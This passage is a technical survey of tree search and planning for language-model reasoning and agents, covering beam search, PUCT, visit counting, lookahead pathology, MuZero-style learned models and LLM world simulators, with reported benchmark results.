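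With real scorers, the best re-ranking system for SQL solved 70.3% of questions in the Spider benchmark, while tree search with the same scorer solved 67.5% and was at least 10 to 20 times slower. That scorer preferred the correct program in 88.5% of test pairs. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that only re-ranking got right. In 17, the scorer had rated a wrong program above a correct one, and they observed that the search would commit to an overrated partial program and barely explore the alternatives. In the other 11, the search had stopped before finding a correct program.

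Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on MATH at budgets of 4 to 256 solutions per problem, scoring both with the PRM trained on their policy's own rollouts. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N at large budgets.

Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which extends each candidate by a few more steps before scoring it. It generally did worse with the same total computation, even though looking ahead should give a better estimate. They took this as a sign that the more powerful search was exploiting the PRM's errors more. The result is also partly explained by the extra computation, since looking three steps ahead took four times as much per candidate and so allowed only a quarter as many candidates.

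They then sorted the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, with the policy and the scorer held fixed, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, and best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest group, neither made much progress.

Yu and colleagues' beam search did worst on hard problems, which seems to contradict Snell and colleagues' result. But Yu and colleagues measured coverage, while Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chosen answer. On a hard problem, 32 or 256 independent samples may well include a correct solution. That solution counts fully toward coverage, but it adds little to accuracy if the PRM can't distinguish it from the wrong ones. Beam search can raise the share of correct solutions before the final choice. On an easy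 problem, independent samples are mostly right already, so a search guided by a flawed score can lower accuracy more than it can raise it. The two studies also defined difficulty differently, one by MATH's own levels and the other by the policy's success rate.

Neither pattern appears in every study. In 2026 Joo and Klabjan compared best-of-N with PRM-guided beam search, using a newer PRM and two small policies. Their beam search kept a quarter of the candidates at each step and extended each of those in four ways, as in one of the settings Snell and colleagues used.

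| Policy and problem set | Best-of-16 | Beam search, 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam search, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Beam search never lost accuracy with the larger budget, and in three of the four rows it gained more than best-of-N did. It also improved with the budget for both policies on two sets of 30 competition problems each. At 64 candidates it was ahead of best-of-N with Phi and level or slightly behind with Qwen. But Joo and Klabjan stopped at 64, while Snell and colleagues went up to 256, so beam search could still fall behind at larger budgets.

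## Errors from the policy's proposals and from visit counting

Even with a perfect scorer, a search can't choose a step that the policy never generates. It can also use up its budget on the wrong branches before scoring the right one.

### Steps the policy rarely writes

Suppose a solution needs three particular steps in a row, and the policy writes each with probability 0.1. Six complete samples include a correct solution 0.6% of the time. A search that draws six candidates at each step and picks among them with a perfect scorer succeeds 10% of the time, using the same amount of text. But if one of the three steps has a probability of 0.001, the search succeeds only 0.13% of the time. Tree search is very efficient at combining several moderately likely steps, but it does little to find a step that the policy almost never proposes.

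Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit for whole solutions in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*. Under their assumptions, nearly all long texts sampled from a policy fall within a narrow band of average log-probability per token, and the chance of sampling a text outside this band shrinks exponentially with length. Their method therefore also splices together parts of different solutions, which can produce texts outside the band. They note that splicing makes unusual candidates more common but not more likely to be correct. The method did better than MCTS on competition mathematics and programming with the same compute, although it also differs in how it scores candidates, which it checks against sub-goals.

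Theorem proving shows how much the proposals matter, because a proof checker rejects every wrong proof. *Reap* (2026) followed a prover through several rounds of reinforcement learning on 244 formal mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved within 32 attempts rose from 62.3% to 79.9%. On the 151 problems that all the tested versions solved, the median search tree shrank from 901 nodes to 3, so the trained prover hardly needed to search.

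Training can also narrow what a policy proposes. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that training a model to get its first answer right can lower its coverage over many samples, because the model becomes overconfident and keeps giving the same wrong answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the reinforcement-trained version of Qwen3-4B covered 66.8% of 120 competition problems with 256 samples each, compared with 68.3% for the original model. A hybrid of the two covered 72.5%, with single-attempt accuracy only about one point below the trained model's.

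This narrowing does not always happen. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) drew 1,024 answers per question and found that mathematics training lowered a Qwen model's coverage by two questions on AIME 2024, from 27 of 30 to 25, but raised it by two on AIME 2025, from 23 to 25. Researchers still disagree about the general effect, and *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) mentions a report that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. A developer choosing a policy for search should therefore compare coverage at the planned budget, since the model with the best single answers may not have the best coverage.

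### A confident prior

PUCT can also neglect a step that the policy did propose. In the earlier three-step example, step C, with a prior of 0.1, was first visited after 43 simulations. With the same settings and a leading step that averages 0.5, the first visit takes about 2,700 simulations for a step with a prior of 0.01, and about 250,000 for one with a prior of 0.001. Language-model searches rarely run even a few hundred simulations, so they effectively exclude such steps.

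*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this delay causes PUCT to overlook tactical traps in games. It tested a search rule that directs some early visits to moves with low priors. The new rule was rated 508.9 and PUCT 508.1, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in PUCT's rating, so the delay may not have weakened PUCT much in those games. For program writing, *Scattered Forest Search* (2024) notes that PUCT depends heavily on the quality of the prior it derives from token probabilities.

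A strong prior can also correct a bad value estimate. *PriorZero* (2026) added a language model's prior to a planner that used a learned dynamics model to play the text adventure Zork. In one case, the player kept walking into a closet and back out. The learned model still favoured going back in, but the language model put most of its probability on the way out, and the combined search selected that action. Early in training, the prior concentrated the search on fewer actions and the player improved faster. Later, visits were spread more evenly than in a comparable system without the language model, and the return was still higher.

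### One idea in several wordings

Sampling more candidates does not necessarily produce more ideas. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) note that a search treats "3+4=7" and "4+3=7" as two different steps. They sorted the candidates at each node into groups of similar meaning and found that the average group size rose in proportion to the number of candidates, so most of the extra candidates were repeats.

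Huang and colleagues found similar repetition in complete continuations on GSM8K. They compared continuations of the same unfinished solution using an embedding model, which represents each text as a vector. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This figure probably overstates the repetition, because embeddings can miss small differences that change the answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that their embedding model often ignored numbers. Still, more similar continuations tended to reach fewer distinct answers, with a correlation of about −0.5.

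Removing duplicates saves a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues merged equivalent steps into one node, which cut MCTS on GSM8K from 10,700 tokens per problem to 3,030, while accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.5%. *EquivPruner* (2025) similarly keeps one representative of each group of equivalent steps. Huang and colleagues instead generated and kept fewer candidates wherever the options at a step were alike. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500 and the model's own confidence as the scorer, this cut MCTS from 134,000 tokens to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. On AIME24, it saved only 31% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of about one problem.

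Huang and colleagues' method cuts the search budget when the candidates are similar. Similar candidates show that the policy is confident in its next step, but that step may still be wrong. If all the candidates share a mistake, the method cuts the budget at a point where the search needs more variety.

Duplicates can also make overestimation worse. Wang and colleagues found that a value network gave quite different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, especially when the problem was hard. If wording affects the score, the network is more likely to overrate a wrong idea when the search contains five phrasings of it instead of one.

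### Counting visits to ideas

In MCTS, duplicates also distort the exploration bonus. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search in which branch A had eight visits and branches B and C had one each. B used the same substitution as A in different words, while C tried another approach. UCT gave B and C the same exploration bonus, although the search had already examined B's idea nine times.

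They calculated the cost for a single choice repeated $T$ times, using UCB1, the selection rule from which UCT derives. The steps fall into groups. Group $c$ contains $m_c$ equivalent steps, each worse than the best step by $\Delta_c$ on average, and the best step has no duplicates. Regret is the total reward lost by trying anything other than the best step. For large $T$ it is approximately

$$R_{\text{separate}} \approx 2\log T\sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}, \qquad R_{\text{shared}} \approx 2\log T\sum_c \frac{1}{\Delta_c}$$

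With separate counts, each wording has its own bonus of $\sqrt{2\log T/N}$. The rule keeps selecting a worse step until this bonus falls below $\Delta_c$, which takes about $2\log T/\Delta_c^2$ visits. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\Delta_c = 0.5$, that is about 55 visits for one wording and 276 for five. If every inferior idea has $m$ wordings, separate counts multiply the regret by $m$. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for trees.

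The theorem predicts the direction of the effect better than its size, because typical language-model searches stop long before they could make 276 visits to one idea. It also depends on the best step having no duplicates, because visiting all five wordings of an idea loses nothing if that idea is the good one.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on the policy's internal representations so that similar branches could share visit counts. Each time a state comes up, the network is trained to predict a new random vector of +1s and −1s. Its best prediction is the average of the vectors drawn for that state so far. After $n$ visits, the mean square of that average is about $1/n$, so the inverse of the mean square estimates the visit count. States with similar representations get similar estimates. During a search, the method uses these estimates only in the exploration bonus. During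 training, it also uses them to choose which solutions the policy learns from.

Changing only the visit counts during inference, with each trained policy kept fixed, raised average accuracy on five sets of competition math problems by 3.79 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 29.00% to 32.79%) and 2.71 points for Qwen3-4B (from 63.79% to 66.50%). On seven question-answering tasks that required looking up documents, the same change gained 0.58 points for one policy and 0.45 for another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these gains were smaller because there was less to share, as the searches effectively had 1.82 branches at the first level, compared with 4.05 in mathematics.

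The search used no learned scorer in these tests. It rewarded solutions whose answer agreed with the current majority, so the gains can't come from correcting a value network's errors. They are also not clear evidence about double counting, because Zhang and colleagues froze the counting network after training, so its counts did not change as the search visited new branches. In effect, the network gave a fixed bonus to reasoning that had been rare during training. Both policies had also trained with the learned counts, which may have given those counts an advantage over ordinary ones.

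### Visits that stay on a few branches

A search can also neglect the best path even when every idea is distinct and every score is exact. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyzes a tree where each step offers a choice to stop or continue. In a tree 20 steps deep, stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to 0. Only continuing all the way gives a reward of 1.

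Continuing looks worse than stopping until the search reaches the end, so only the exploration bonus sends visits that way. If $m_d$ is the number of visits to the point $d$ steps along the chain, AlphaZero's rule with equal priors requires

$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

before it finds the reward, where $D$ is the depth and $c$ is the exploration constant times the prior. The required visits therefore roughly square with each step back toward the root. With $D = 20$ and $c = 2$, the general bound gives at least $2^{256}$ simulations, or more than $10^{77}$. (The paper prints $2^{2048}$ for this case, apparently by using natural logarithms in a formula that needs base 2.) Trying every path would take about a million.

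This is a worst case, and a search that never revisits finished paths would avoid it. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such results don't explain why UCT works well in practice in games like Go. The example does show that the visit rule can fail even with a good scorer.

### A search that improved when only the allocation changed

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem in language-model search. They repeated the AlphaZero-style experiments of Feng and colleagues with larger budgets, using a fine-tuned Llama2-7B and a value network trained on its solutions. They compared the usual search with their own version, ReSCALE, which uses the same model and value network but distributes simulations differently.

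| Task and budget | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, small | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, medium | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, large | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

*Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) explains that the selection rule in MCTS was designed to keep cumulative regret low, which makes sense if every trial of a poor option does harm. The idea behind ReSCALE is that a planner has a different goal, since it only needs the step it finally takes to be good. Simulating a bad step uses only computation, and may be worthwhile if it helps rule that step out.

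ReSCALE first chooses which candidates to consider at the root. It adds a random number $g$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each candidate's prior and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling steps in proportion to their priors without drawing any step twice. *MiniZero* (2023) describes the same procedure for board games and Atari.

Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among the chosen candidates in rounds, dropping the lower-scoring half after each round. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it runs three rounds of 8 simulations.

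| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Candidates left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The two finalists end with seven simulations each, so no candidate can receive more than 29% of the budget. Under PUCT, which has no such cap, the overrated step C in the earlier example received 57 of 100 simulations.

After each round, ReSCALE ranks the candidates by

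$$g + \log P + (50 + N_{\max})\,v$$

where $P$ is the prior, $v$ is the backed-up value and $N_{\max}$ is the highest visit count at the root. After the first round, a lead of 0.1 in value adds 5.1 to the total. The prior of a rival would have to be about 160 times higher to cancel that. ReSCALE therefore relies on the value network at least as heavily as PUCT does, and it would almost always return step C if the scorer kept rating C at 0.80. It can only correct an error that shows up when the search looks further down the branch.

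*Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the same approach to design quantum circuits, states that the method is guaranteed to improve on the policy if the value estimates at the root are accurate.

### How much of the decline came from allocation

Both searches used the same language model and value network, so the scorer's errors alone can't explain why one search declined on GSM8K and the other improved. Part of the decline must have come from how the search allocated simulations and used the results. In a separate test with 50 simulations, ReSCALE solved 60.1%. Switching from Sequential Halving back to PUCT lowered this by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

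The scorer may still have contributed. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that led to wrong answers and found that a few steps had received most of the visits, and that this concentration increased with the budget. A step that the scorer overrated would produce the same pattern. A search that has correctly found the best step also concentrates its visits, so comparing these trees with ones that led to right answers would have been more informative. The larger budgets allowed more simulations, more candidates and deeper trees, so the table doesn't show which of the three caused the decline.

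Even after the decline, the large-budget search solved 53.6% of GSM8K problems, which matched the 53.4% solved by best-of-32 with the same value network. Its main disadvantage was that it used about five times as many tokens as best-of-32, which used about 3,500 per problem. On the Game of 24, the drop from 84.3% to 82.9% is close to the variation between settings, and best-of-32 solved only 54.1%.

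In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) give further evidence that allocation matters. They noticed that MCTS often opens new branches too late to finish them within the token budget. Their version reduces the exploration bonus as the budget runs out and increasingly favours deeper, nearly complete solutions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest MATH-500 problems, with the same reward model scoring the solutions.

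| Tokens per problem | Standard MCTS | Budget-aware MCTS | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 20,000 | 40.6% | 46.5% | 43.8% |
| 30,000 | 43.0% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

Better allocation removed most of the gap between MCTS and repeated sampling, but it gave MCTS a clear advantage only at 20,000 tokens. On AIME problems, both forms of MCTS did better than repeated sampling on average, though all three methods solved fewer than 11% of the problems.

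### Lookahead pathology

In the 1980s, game researchers found a similar decline in minimax search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes that each player will choose the best move. Deeper search had always seemed to help in chess, but it led to worse moves in some artificial board-splitting games. This became known as lookahead pathology.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) recounts the explanation that researchers later settled on. The effect is strongest when each position has many possible moves, when nearby positions differ greatly in true value, and when the scorer can return only a few distinct values. In real games, neighboring positions are usually very similar, which helps explain why deeper search works in chess.

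Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether MCTS has the same problem. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one of the players. When the player to move can win, one move is guaranteed to preserve the win, and each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$, which they call the critical rate. At $\gamma = 1$, only one move preserves the win.

They proved that more search can then lead to worse decisions even with a perfect scorer, if the exploration constant is high enough to make the search spread evenly over the tree. Consider $\gamma = 1$ with two moves per position. Directly below the root, the right move leads to a win and the wrong one to a loss. One level further down, 100% of positions after the right move are wins for the first player, compared with 50% after the wrong move, because the opponent can now blunder too. At the next level the shares are 50% and 25%, and then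 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at every level and is about 3 points by the sixth. With $b$ moves per position, it shrinks by a factor of

$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

per level, so with ten moves it falls tenfold each time. MCTS averages over all the positions it has visited, and in an evenly explored tree most of them are deep. The averages for the right and wrong moves therefore become almost indistinguishable.

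The proof requires an unrealistic exploration constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 nodes, but the effect also appeared in experiments with much lower constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations, with scores drawn from the distribution of a chess program's evaluations. At $\gamma = 1$, accuracy fell with more search for every exploration constant and branching factor they tried. At 0.9, it fell mainly when the branching factor and exploration constant were both high, and at 0.5 the effect almost disappeared. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, although the rate varies during a real game. They left open whether MCTS shows the effect in real applications.

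Ugadiarov and colleagues compare the decline in their language-model search to lookahead pathology. In both, accuracy falls as the search budget grows, but the causes appear to differ. Nguyen and Ramanujan's proof depends on too much exploration, while Ugadiarov and colleagues found that their search made too many visits to too few branches.

The result for a perfect scorer also depends on having an opponent. In a game, a losing position can have many winning positions below it because the opponent may blunder, but in a reasoning tree, nothing below a dead end can succeed. If the scorer gives 1 to every state from which success is possible and 0 to every dead end, a dead-end branch always averages 0, while a good branch averages more than 0 from its first visit. Uniform exploration can make the difference between these averages very small but can't reverse it.

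A small difference is still dangerous when a learned scorer guides the search, because modest errors can then change which branch has the higher average. Nguyen and Ramanujan mention earlier reports of lookahead pathology in path-finding, which has no opponent, so something similar could occur in language trees. To test this, researchers would need to measure how often a wrong step in a reasoning tree is fatal and compare the decline under exact and learned scores, which Ugadiarov and colleagues did not do.

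## Planning inside a learned or simulated environment

In most of the reasoning searches described so far, the scorer could misjudge a state's value, but the search always had an exact record of the state. When a policy adds a line to a proof, the search can explore the longer text and then discard it. By contrast, the page that appears after a click on "Place order" depends on the shop's server, its stock and the contents of the basket, and the search can't try the click on one branch and then return to the page as it was. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) gives the difficulty of backtracking as one reason that tree search is often impractical on real websites.

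A search can avoid the problem if it has a program that computes outcomes, as a chess program does. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based environment models, describes systems in which a language model writes such a program for a new game or software interface. The program's outcomes are repeatable, and people can inspect its code. But this works only where code can express how the environment behaves, and each environment needs its own program.

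In all other environments, looking ahead requires a dynamics model, which adds a second source of error. The scorer may give an accurate value to a predicted state that the action would never have produced.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero learns its dynamics model from play. It consists of three learned functions:

$$z^0 = h(o_t), \qquad (z^{k+1}, u^k) = g(z^k, a), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

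The representation function $h$ turns the current observation $o_t$, such as the game screen, into a list of numbers called a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and a predicted reward $u$. The prediction function $f$ outputs a policy $p$ and a value estimate $v$ for any latent state.

The search starts from $z^0$ and uses the PUCT rule. When a simulation reaches an action that has no node yet, $g$ produces the new latent state and $f$ supplies its prior and value. The backup combines the predicted rewards along the path with that value. After $h$ has encoded the real screen, the search receives no new information from the game until MuZero acts. At a depth of 20, the latent state comes from applying $g$ 20 times in a row, starting from $z^0$.

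For training, MuZero takes a segment of recorded play, encodes the first observation, and applies $g$ along the actions that the player actually took. At each of $K$ steps it compares three predictions with three targets:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u^k, r_{t+k}) + \ell^{v}(v^k, V_{t+k}) + \ell^{p}(p^k, \pi_{t+k})\Big]$$

The reward target $r$ is the reward the game gave. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from that position. The value target adds up the next $n$ real rewards and then uses the search's own value estimate for everything after them:

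$$V_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n v^{\text{search}}_{t+n}$$

MuZero's dynamics model learns to predict rewards, values and policies, but not observations, so no term in its training loss compares a latent state with a screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. In a racing game, for example, the latent state can leave out the clouds.

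A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them, whatever its internal states look like. Planning with the model is guaranteed to be optimal only if the set contains every deterministic policy, but MuZero trains only on data from policies it has followed.

The latent states can also drift. According to *UniZero* (2024), which introduced a transformer-based MuZero-style system, the state $g$ predicts for a later moment may not match the state $h$ computes from the real screen at that moment, and this mismatch makes planning unstable. Some later systems add a loss that penalizes the difference.

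### Actions the model has rarely seen

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model supports planning. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three games without randomness (Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, Lunar Lander, and Atari's Breakout). The model predicted the total reward of very short action sequences almost exactly. Its error grew with sequence length, even for actions that MuZero itself would choose and within the 5 or 10 steps that its training covered.

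They then listed every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, from sampled states. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. If the model gives a better policy the wrong value, a longer search inside the model will not find that policy.

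To isolate the dynamics model's contribution, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This "free search" partly worked in Cart Pole, but far less well than with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned prior, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than with the true rules. It never beat the policy alone in Breakout.

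The prior seems to keep the search where the model is accurate. MuZero learns its prior from the choices that produced the model's training data, so the actions to which it gives high probability tend to be common in that data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that search with the learned prior stayed closer to those actions and made smaller value errors than search with equal priors. A low prior delayed the visit to an overrated step in the earlier three-step example, and in MuZero it also marks actions on which the model has little data. This protection weakens as the search budget grows, because PUCT eventually visits low-prior actions too.

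In these tests, MuZero with its value network still played substantially better with search than without it in all three games. But much of that improvement may come from the value network rather than from a dynamics model that can evaluate unfamiliar plans.

### How much planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed search from different parts of MuZero and measured how much performance fell on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a box-pushing puzzle and Go on a small board. On their scale, 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full system.

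| Where MuZero used full search | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search at test time added little on most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum.

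Hamrick and colleagues then raised the budget in the final test to 625 simulations, from the 10 to 50 used in training, on every task except Go. The median reward fell 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal system. They suggest this may reflect errors building up in the dynamics model. A maze experiment separates this cause from others more clearly. On mazes unlike those in training, the agent's reward started to fall at about 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with an exact simulator. The learned model therefore made the decline start at a smaller budget, though search can also harm such agents when the model is exact, because value errors remain.

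On the ordinary tasks, predicting the environment more accurately improved test-time performance surprisingly little. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised the median reward by about 2 points over the normal system. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results didn't change.

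### A language model as the simulator

A language model can use what it learned from ordinary text to predict outcomes in an environment, even without recorded play from that environment. Given a description of the current state and a proposed action, it writes a description of the next state. A person or another program can read and check this description, unlike MuZero's latent states.

RAP, by Hao and colleagues, was an early design of this kind, and it ran its whole search without contact with a real environment. In block-stacking, the prediction gives each block's new position. In a mathematics problem, it is the new conclusion that follows from a derivation step, as *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) describes. A block-stacking prediction can be false, but the split between proposing and predicting is mostly a formality in mathematics because there is no outside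 environment for the text to misdescribe.

WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied the idea to websites. The language model proposes several actions for the current page, describes what each would lead to, sometimes for a few steps ahead, and scores these imagined outcomes. The agent takes the action with the best score, then plans its next action from the real page instead of the imagined one. WebDreamer did substantially better on three benchmarks than agents that act without looking ahead. It was competitive with tree search and four to five times as efficient. A 7-billion-parameter simulator trained on 3.1 million synthetic web interactions performed about as well as GPT-4o in the same role.

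How much of the next state the simulator should write depends on the environment. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, and a click may change only a few of them, so many systems predict only the change. Li and colleagues report that WebDreamer's short descriptions of changes worked about as well as full page code when looking a few steps ahead, but got worse fastest as the lookahead grew.

The overall accuracy of a predicted page can be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that a predicted shop page may match the real one almost word for word and still omit the product the agent is looking for. That prediction is less useful for choosing an action than a loose paraphrase that mentions the product.

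### When a wrong prediction becomes a premise

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of an agent that tries to open a door and wrongly predicts that it has opened. If the agent doesn't check, it plans its route through the next room.

In a search tree, the door is open in every node below that prediction. The policy proposes sensible steps for someone in the next room, the simulator describes what they would find there, and the scorer rates the results. Each of these outputs can be correct if the door is in fact open. Running more simulations on the branch only adds more high ratings.

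A state error is harder to correct than a scoring error. In an ordinary reasoning tree, a more accurate scorer can lower the estimate of an overrated branch. But if the branch depends on a false state, such as a door wrongly predicted to be open, even a perfect scorer may return 0.9, because that is the correct value for a state in which the door is open.

Even a low error rate per step adds up over a long path. If the prediction at step $k$ is wrong with probability $e_k$, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one error in $H$ steps is

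$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{H}(1-e_k)$$

With the same error rate at every step, this gives:

| Error rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |

The independence assumption is convenient but unrealistic, and Song and Cai use the formula only as a reference point. Errors tend to cluster in difficult environments. If a simulator is wrong 10% of the time on half of all websites and never wrong on the others, its average error rate is 5%, but only 33% of its ten-step predictions contain an error, instead of the 40% given by the formula. However, the formula counts a path with one error the same as a path with six. After the first mistake, the simulator predicts from a false state, so further mistakes become more likely and the imagined path can end far from anything the real environment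 would produce.

Search makes the problem worse by comparing many paths. Among eight separate five-step paths with a 5% error rate per step, the chance that at least one contains an error is 87%, again assuming independence. Many errors will lower a path's estimated value or leave it unchanged. But a search for high estimates favors paths whose errors raise their estimated value, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

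As a remedy, Song and Cai propose that a small network, trained on real transitions, also predict the next state. When its prediction and the language model's disagree strongly about what will change, the language model has to revise its prediction or its action. In their tests, this method had a success rate of 83.8%, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that replanned as it went. These tests mostly used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini's behavior rather than the model itself, so they are only weak evidence about real agents.

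### Good next steps, poor procedures

Li and colleagues report that language models trained on recorded episodes predict a single next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text games. Real software is harder to predict. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks in web browsers and desktop programs.

In one test, three models had to pick the real next page from two similar options, given the current page and an action. They were right 77%, 81% and 86% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so these scores overstate how often the models could tell which page was real. If a model can identify the right page in some cases and guesses in the rest, 77% accuracy means it can identify the page in 54% of cases, and 86% means 72%.

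In another test, the models wrote a complete procedure for a task, and a language model judged whether it agreed with a reference procedure from a tutorial. Only 50%, 55% and 65% of the procedures agreed. When the models could read retrieved tutorials, the figures rose to 90%, 85% and 95%. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, because the reference procedures also came from tutorials. The test also covered only 40 tasks, and writing a procedure is not exactly the same as predicting states one by one. The results still suggest that the models often lacked specific knowledge of the software, such as which menu contains a command, and a longer search inside the same model would not supply that knowledge.

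Mei and colleagues also varied how far ahead their agents looked. WebDreamer's success rate stopped improving after about two imagined steps and then declined. Their own system, which gives the simulator relevant tutorials, peaked at about three. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on desktop tasks with existing tutorials, it completed 38.5%, compared with 31.2% for WebDreamer and 28.5% for an agent without lookahead. On tasks without ready-made tutorials, WebDreamer did slightly worse than no lookahead with two of three models and slightly better with the third. Mei and colleagues had to write tutorials from other recorded sessions to improve results there.

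### Predicted gains that never arrive

Websites usually change only when the user acts, but in many environments other people act at the same time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested language models as simulators of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect together. Once all the orders are known, the rules determine the next board exactly, so a program can check every prediction.

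A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it saw everyone's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it saw only the agent's own. Ni and colleagues then had the models predict five rounds in a row, starting each round either from the real board or from the board they had just predicted. The table shows how well the fifth predicted board matched the real one, as an F1 score over individual units.

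| Model | All orders known: from real boards | All orders known: from its own predictions | Only own orders known: from real boards | Only own orders known: from its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |

This comparison measures how errors compound directly, because the model and the round are the same and only the starting board differs. The scores for real boards should be discounted somewhat, since most units stay put and predicting no movement already scores 81.5 over a single round. Accumulated errors still cause large losses, especially when the model has to predict what the other players will do.

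Ni and colleagues also let an agent choose its orders using the simulator. The agent sampled up to ten candidate sets of orders, used a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to predict the board after each, and chose the set with the best predicted result. When the simulator was given the other players' orders, results improved with more candidates, and with ten the agent did nearly as well as one that used the real rules. When the simulator was given only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidates but the actual gain stayed close to zero, which is inflation in the sense defined at the start.

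The same pattern appeared in longer plans. Without the other players' orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the fine-tuned models and GPT-6-Sol than in the real game. When Ni and colleagues replayed those plans under the real rules, the plans succeeded far less often than ones made under the real rules.

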